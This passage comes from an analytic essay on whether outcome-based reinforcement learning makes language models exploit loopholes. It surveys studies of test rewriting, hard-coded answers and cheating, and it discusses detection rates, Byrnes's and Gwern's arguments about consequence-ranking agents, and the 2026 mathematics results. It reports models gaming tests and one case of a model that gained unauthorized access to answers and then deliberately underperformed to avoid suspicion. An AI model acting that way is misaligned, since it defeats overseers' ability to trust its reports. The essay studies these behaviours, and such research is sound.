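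These programs look like honest mistakes, so they are a poor example of loophole-seeking, but they do show that training on a flawed outcome reward can leave errors about as common as before. Li and colleagues place this result and Countdown-Code on opposite sides of a dispute over whether reinforcement learning only carries over exploits the model already had or makes them more common. They suggest that the answer depends on how many problems the same wrong answer works on. Rewriting the test works on every arithmetic problem, so each success makes the model more likely to do it on all the others, whereas a buggy program for one Python task earns no reward on the next. This would explain why the two studies disagree, though Li and colleagues tested the idea only in their tiny multiplication model.

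Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, found that two instruction-tuned models, with 3 and 4 billion parameters, tried to change tests from the start of reinforcement learning. The models had to solve difficult programming problems, and any test function they wrote replaced the real one. Many of the first answers included such a function, but most of these answers failed because the new tests contained real checks that the model's own program couldn't pass. After about ten steps the models went back to trying to solve the problems, with little success. After about 25 steps they returned to rewriting the tests, this time with functions that only printed a message and so always passed.

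Wu and Tang call the first phase "failed hacking." That may be too harsh, since a model that adds demanding tests to its own program could just be doing what careful programmers do. The later functions, which checked nothing, are much harder to excuse. The difficulty of earning reward honestly also mattered. When the problems were easier, the 4-billion-parameter model kept solving them honestly and never went back to rewriting tests.

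Very few measurements exist for models that have only been pretrained. In Hu and colleagues' experiment on documents about reward hacking, the untreated base models hacked roughly 4% to 5% of tasks, but only by a loose definition of hacking. Nobody seems to have run a purely pretrained model through the agent benchmarks on which R1-Zero and o3 scored badly. The results would be hard to interpret, because a base model may continue the prompt as a document instead of treating it as a task.

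Very low starting rates also take many samples to detect. *SimHack* (2026), a study of two loophole environments built from programming problems, samples up to 1,024 answers per problem before reinforcement learning begins. If a model used an exploit once in a thousand answers, 1,024 samples would reveal it about 64% of the time, and forty samples would reveal it only 4% of the time. Reinforcement learning can still find and strengthen a behavior that rare.

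### What a measured rate contains

To enter the figures as a successful loophole, an exploit has to happen, work and be noticed. Its measured rate is therefore a product:

$$P(\text{attempt}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{attempt}) \times P(\text{detection} \mid \text{success})$$

Suppose two models each attempt exploits on 10% of their tasks, and researchers detect 90% of successful exploits. If the weaker model succeeds in 10% of its attempts and the stronger one in 80%, their measured exploit rates are 0.9% and 7.2%. The stronger model's measured rate is eight times higher, even though both attempt exploits equally often.

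Studies that count attempts partly avoid this problem. Kouremetis and colleagues counted failed cheating, and Thaman's rules flag actions such as reading a forbidden file, whether or not the model completes the task. But even an attempt takes some ability. DeepSeek-R1 was the only model in Kouremetis and colleagues' study that never tried to cheat, but it also passed none of the 23 challenges when given no warning. The absence of attempts is therefore weak evidence about its inclinations, especially since R1 exploited Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' tasks 56% more often than V3.

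Training pipelines differ in more than one respect too. R1-Zero had outcome-based reinforcement learning, but it also skipped the supervised finetuning and preference tuning that might have taught it not to cheat, which could explain some of its excess over V3. R1 had a more conventional mixture of stages, and its 56% increase over V3 is much smaller than the roughly 23-fold gap between R1-Zero and V3 in Thaman's benchmark. The two figures come from different tasks and aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that the gap in Thaman's benchmark overstates the effect of outcome-based training when developers combine it with other methods.

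Detection methods can also miss exploits. Thaman checked 50 runs that his rules had passed as clean and found no missed exploits, but a sample of that size is compatible with a true miss rate of almost 6%, which is higher than the exploit rate he reports for more than half of his models. In *EvilGenie*, the GPT-5 judge missed two of the 12 known hacks, both on problems whose tests were faulty or too narrow. Three of Claude Sonnet 4's solutions relied on a pattern in the test data, and all three also passed the hidden tests.

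A capable model may also make detection harder on purpose. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos, which describes a model that gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". If newer models did this often, their measured loophole use could fall while their actual use rose, but one documented case doesn't show that the behavior is common.

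The gap between two models also depends on what counts as an exploit. On *EvilGenie*'s ordinary problems, Claude Sonnet 4 hard-coded test answers 2.1% of the time and GPT-5 did so 0.7% of the time. Claude also submitted rough heuristics, programs that work on many inputs without solving the general problem, 20.7% of the time, compared with 0.7% for GPT-5. Counting these heuristics as exploits makes the gap much larger, but some people would consider them a reasonable best effort.

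The task matters at least as much as the model. GPT-5 hard-coded answers on one of *EvilGenie*'s 145 ordinary problems and on four of its nine ambiguous ones, where the tests reject some correct answers. The evaluation organization METR found reward hacking in 2.3% of its runs with GPT-5. Across a group of leading models in 2025, it found a rate of 0.7% on a general set of tasks and over 30% on a set of research engineering tasks. Kouremetis and colleagues note that stricter wording reduced cheating from over 85% to as little as 1% on Zhong and colleagues' impossible tests, which a model can pass only by cheating.

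A model's rate of loophole use therefore means little without the task and instructions behind it. Comparisons within one study are more reliable, and before-and-after comparisons are the most reliable.

### Is outcome-based training necessary or sufficient?

The rates don't support the simplest form of the strong claim, that models without outcome-based training never use loopholes. In each of Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' pairs, the earlier model must have exploited some tasks, since a percentage increase can't start from zero. Before any training in Khalifa and colleagues' study, the models produced a few HumanEval solutions that the monitor flagged as cheats.

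A defender of the strong claim can answer that none of these models is a clean test of it. Some had earlier reinforcement learning, and others learned from text by models that did. Even a purely pretrained model would have learned from plenty of code by people who cut corners. These are good reasons to expect rates above zero, but they also mean that developers can't assume a model trained by imitation won't use loopholes unless they know what it imitated.

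The evidence supports the weak claim better. Outcome-based training raised loophole use in all four open pairs, in several of the arithmetic models and, on a related measure, in o3. The arithmetic experiment also separates the effects of the two training stages more clearly than any comparison of finished models, since imitation left hacking close to zero and reinforcement learning then raised it to 96%.

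Outcome-based training is not sufficient to make models use loopholes, either. Six of the eight models in Countdown-Code were trained by reinforcement learning with a test they could edit, and got better at arithmetic instead of learning to edit the test. In Thaman's benchmark, the upper limit on loophole use by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 on standard tasks was about 1.3%, despite their extensive training. This is consistent with the argument, because a system that ranks actions by whether the program really works gains nothing from writing a special case to pass a test.

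What training rewards may therefore matter more than the amount of training. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues cite Anthropic's explanation that Claude 3.7 Sonnet special-cased tests at least partly because its training had rewarded special-casing. A developer who finds and removes such rewards can reduce loophole use without giving up outcome-based training. But the Claude models that scored zero on standard tasks scored slightly above zero when honest work became harder, and researchers have tested them on far fewer kinds of task than users will give them.

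## Whether highly capable systems can do without ranking by consequences

The argument about loopholes would offer little protection if it applied only to systems too weak for anyone to want. Steven Byrnes argues in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (February 2026) that this is roughly our situation, because he thinks any AI far more capable than people will rank its actions by their consequences.

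### Two explanations for impressive results

An AI that picked its actions at random would almost never found a successful company or invent a new branch of science. Byrnes reasons that if an AI does such things, something must explain how it finds the right actions, and he thinks only two explanations work in practice. Either the AI searches for actions that lead to results it prefers, or it has learned to do what skilled people would do.

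Byrnes credits imitation with nearly all of the ability of today's language models, but he doesn't think imitation can take a system far beyond the human data it learned from. If language models keep relying on imitation, he expects a different kind of AI that ranks by consequences to reach superintelligence instead. If developers find a way to take language models far beyond human data, he expects them to do it by making the models rank by consequences. He expects someone to try, because an AI that could invent new industries by itself would be worth an enormous amount of money.

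### The closed box

In the comments, Byrnes illustrates the claim about imitation with a thought experiment. Someone seals millions of language models in a box with a virtual world and no new data from outside, then opens it after the equivalent of thousands of years. Byrnes thinks that language models as we know them could not have made the kind of progress that people made between 30,000 BC and today.

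The models could record new knowledge in textbooks and reread them, but Byrnes thinks language models cope badly with a large body of connected ideas that nothing in their training resembles. A model trained before anyone had invented linear algebra, for instance, would have to learn about matrices, eigenvectors and dual spaces entirely from notes. So the models' parameters would have to change as they learned, and something would have to decide which new ideas to train on. If the models kept whatever seemed right, their mistakes would compound. Byrnes concludes that the selection needs some ground truth, which would act as an objective and eventually outweigh everything the models had learned from human text.

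Suppose each round of learning replaces 5% of what shapes a model's behavior. After 100 rounds, the original human text accounts for only 0.6% of it. One commenter suggests repeating character training, which teaches a model to behave decently, in every round. If character training made up a tenth of the new material, its share would settle at a tenth instead of disappearing, so dilution isn't inevitable. That still might not be enough, since the other nine tenths could reward the model for getting around its character training.

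Another commenter points out that people invented writing, so a perfect imitator of people would invent things too. Byrnes replies that a language model can imitate Joe today, and Joe after a month of studying category theory (an abstract branch of mathematics), but not the way Joe changes during that month. He expects that a model that read the diaries of 1,000 people learning category theory would learn the theory and the usual misconceptions, but not how to make sense of a field that nobody has invented yet. He offers no experiment to support this prediction about how far such models generalize. As the commenter notes, the reply also changes the claim, because the limit would then come from models imitating human learning badly and not from imitation itself.

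Others question whether there are only two explanations. A model could, for example, think at length and then train on its best conclusions. Byrnes expects errors to build up in that case too. He adds that if another approach could plausibly lead to superintelligence, many people would be working on it and he would have heard of it. That is a reasonable ground for doubt, but it doesn't rule out a third explanation.

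People plan for results and have built a civilization, yet most of them care about others, so the word "ruthless" does not describe them well. Byrnes attributes this care to evolved social instincts, and he says that a way to build something similar into AI "probably exists", although nobody has found it. His conclusion is therefore about what happens by default. As with the failing test, a system that ranks by consequences need not look for loopholes if the results it prefers include keeping to the purpose of a rule.

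### Why tools tend to become agents

The essayist Gwern reaches a similar conclusion by considering competition between AI systems. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* responds to proposals like Karnofsky's, in which an AI only gives information and people decide what to do with it. Gwern argues that agents will outcompete such tools commercially and learn better than they do.

The commercial argument is that people are slow and make mistakes. If a human reviewer accounts for half of a trading system's decision time, even an infinitely fast algorithm can only double the system's speed. In "advanced chess", where people play with help from programs, the human partners at first improved the play. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human errors, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. Users also tend to want the result rather than advice. Someone who asks for directions,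 for example, would usually prefer to get there without driving.

Gwern considers the argument about learning more important. A system that can act can choose which examples to study, which experiments to run and how long to think about each question. In a trial of several treatments, assigning more patients to the comparisons that turn out to be hardest can improve efficiency by 50% or more over equal groups. Gwern also offers a short proof that the best agent must do at least as well as the best tool, because an agent can always become a tool by choosing not to act. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn in which cases acting doesn't help, and that it plans far enough ahead for the benefits of experimenting to outweigh the losses.

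The proof does not establish how large the advantage is, and it compares the best possible systems, judged by what people really want. A real agent that learns from a flawed score can do worse than a more limited system. In Farquhar and colleagues' coding experiment, the ordinary agent earned more training reward than the short-sighted one but did worse on good tests.

Gwern also defines actions broadly enough to include a network's choice of which parts of its input to process, which a network can make without forecasting anything in the world. But to choose an experiment, a system has to compare what each one would reveal. So only part of the advantage Gwern describes requires ranking by consequences, though it is probably the part that matters most for new science.

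The worry that safety and usefulness conflict is much older than this debate. Gwern quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who in 1960 compared intelligent machines to slaves whose owners want them to be both clever and obedient, and warned, "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together."

### Leaving the agency to code

Bengio and colleagues address this objection in an appendix to their 2026 safety argument. They accept that a competitive AI system may have to gather information, use tools and run experiments, but deny that the predictor inside it needs goals. A scaffold or a person can take the actions, under explicit criteria that others can audit, while the predictor only estimates what is true and what each action would cause.

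They require that any call to a tool, such as a database or simulation, reduce the error on the current question, and that its result enter the predictor only as evidence. If a learned component selects the calls, a call should count as successful when it improves the predictor's accuracy, whatever its later effects. The predictor can also use records of past tool use to learn what tools are likely to return.

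As with the bank-run forecasts, such a system as a whole would still rank by consequences, but it would do so in code that people can read. It could therefore get some, but not all, of the benefits of agency that Gwern describes. Bengio and colleagues say that their safety argument no longer applies if developers train the predictor on its own interactions, with feedback from the results, which is how Gwern expects the most capable systems to learn. They also leave the design of a full agent outside the paper's scope, so they have shown how the parts could fit together but not that the resulting agent would be competitive.

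In Byrnes's closed box, the scaffold would choose the experiments, and each new training run would include their results. Accuracy would then be the ground truth for training the predictor. Byrnes would probably say that the scaffold's own goals are now the problem, and that code simple enough to audit couldn't direct centuries of research. Whether such code could do so depends on how much the scaffold can rely on the predictor to judge what to try next.

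### The mathematics results of autumn 2026

Recent results in mathematics partially test these positions. In September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a computer-checked proof by an internal system that the equations for fluid motion can develop a singularity in finite time, a question that had been open for about 90 years. On October 6 the company released 722 more manuscripts by an internal model, apparently the same one. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that these fall into 372 groups and that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. If each group covers one problem, the model made progress on about 9% of the problems.

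Other systems produced major results too. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum speed-ups.

These results count against a simple reading of Byrnes's claim, that language models can only reuse what people have already worked out. His actual claim is harder to test, because he allows that a language model, like a human expert, can go a little beyond what others have done. In his closed box, models would have to create whole new fields that build on one another, without human help. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average October result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Solving a famous problem that way goes more than a little beyond earlier work, but it doesn't require a model to keep learning for centuries.

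### Where the ability came from

OpenAI's October announcement describes the computing used and includes ten summaries of the model's reasoning, but doesn't explain how the company trained the model. The best public evidence on that is a later post, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which OpenAI's chief scientist writes that the various methods behind modern AI are mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data (Pachocki, 2026).

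He supports this with OpenAI's figures for log-perplexity, a model's average pretraining loss per token, which is lower for better predictions. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms per token, the drop from 0.91 to 0.76 makes a typical 100-token passage about three million times more probable. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that.

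So the mathematical results came while OpenAI's predictors were improving unusually fast, which fits Pachocki's view. But the test text was OpenAI's own code, not mathematics, and other parts of the training may have improved over the same months. A better predictor also isn't necessarily a better imitator of people. Genewein and colleagues suggest that developers may overcome a shortage of good data by training on data that AI systems generate through their own interactions. If developers kept only the successful attempts, a model that only predicted this text would be imitating behavior selected by outcome.

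OpenAI's earlier mathematical models point to a role for reinforcement learning. The Decoder reported that the company's 2025 Olympiad model was a general reasoning model that used recent advances in reinforcement learning. Members of that team told Scientific American that proofs are harder to grade than numerical answers, so the reward may have depended on judgment as well as a fixed check. In 2026 OpenAI tried a model on a set of research problems called First Proof while still training it to be rigorous and to think for long periods. It solved two problems at first and, by the company's estimate, at least three more as training continued. That training clearly helped, but OpenAI's researcher didn't say what kind it was, and none of this establishes how the company trained the autumn model.

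Search around the model also contributed, at least to the Navier–Stokes proof. Kanchwala, in *OpenAI Claims 'Internal AI Model' Just Cracked A $1 Million Math Mystery*, reports that roughly 10,000 agents worked in parallel. Willison (2026), in a post with the same title as OpenAI's, quotes the company as saying that the agents reached the result about 88 hours after the first ones started. If all of them had run the whole time, they would have done about as much work as a single agent running for a century.

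Some of the ideas may also have come from people. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had worked on closely related problems for almost a year and had put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Willison quotes Buckmaster as saying he asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on those sessions and got no answer. According to *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026), OpenAI said its researchers and agents had not accessed the pair's private data, but it couldn't rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. There is no proof that this happened, and even if it did, it could hardly explain progress on hundreds of other problems.

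Byrnes has said he would definitely be confused if a company skipped pretraining, used only reinforcement learning and got a system that wasn't ruthless. He might also be confused if trained models found answers that the base model would produce with a probability of something like $10^{-100}$, however cleverly anyone sampled from it. The autumn results don't settle either case, because OpenAI didn't report in its announcements what the base model could do alone.

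Ranking by results also carries little risk in mathematics. A proof checker tests exactly what mathematicians want from a proof, provided the formal statement matches the question they meant to ask. As in chess, a system can search extensively for a valid proof with little chance of finding a harmful substitute. Byrnes himself is happy for ruthless AIs to play chess or design chips. So even if outcome-based training supplied most of a system's mathematical ability, that wouldn't show that equally capable systems would be ruthless in business or politics.

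For the same reason, mathematics suits Bengio and colleagues' design. Their predictor could estimate whether a proof sketch is likely to work, the scaffold could choose which sketches to develop, and a checker could test the finished proofs. Their rules allow proven statements to enter the next dataset as facts, so the system could build on its own theorems without any reward for their effects on the world. The checker would stop errors from compounding but wouldn't separate trivial theorems from important ones, so the scaffold would still need a way to decide which questions and definitions were worth pursuing. OpenAI built the systems behind the autumn results differently, so those results don't show that a predictor trained under Bengio and colleagues' restrictions could match them.

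A more direct test would be to give the same problems to the base model, before any reinforcement learning, and check a very large number of its attempts by computer. If the base model proved a theorem even once in a million attempts, pretraining would deserve most of the credit. If it never came close, later training or the search around the model must have contributed much more. Looking up the probability the base model assigns to the published proof wouldn't work, because any particular long text is extremely improbable, even if its ideas are not.
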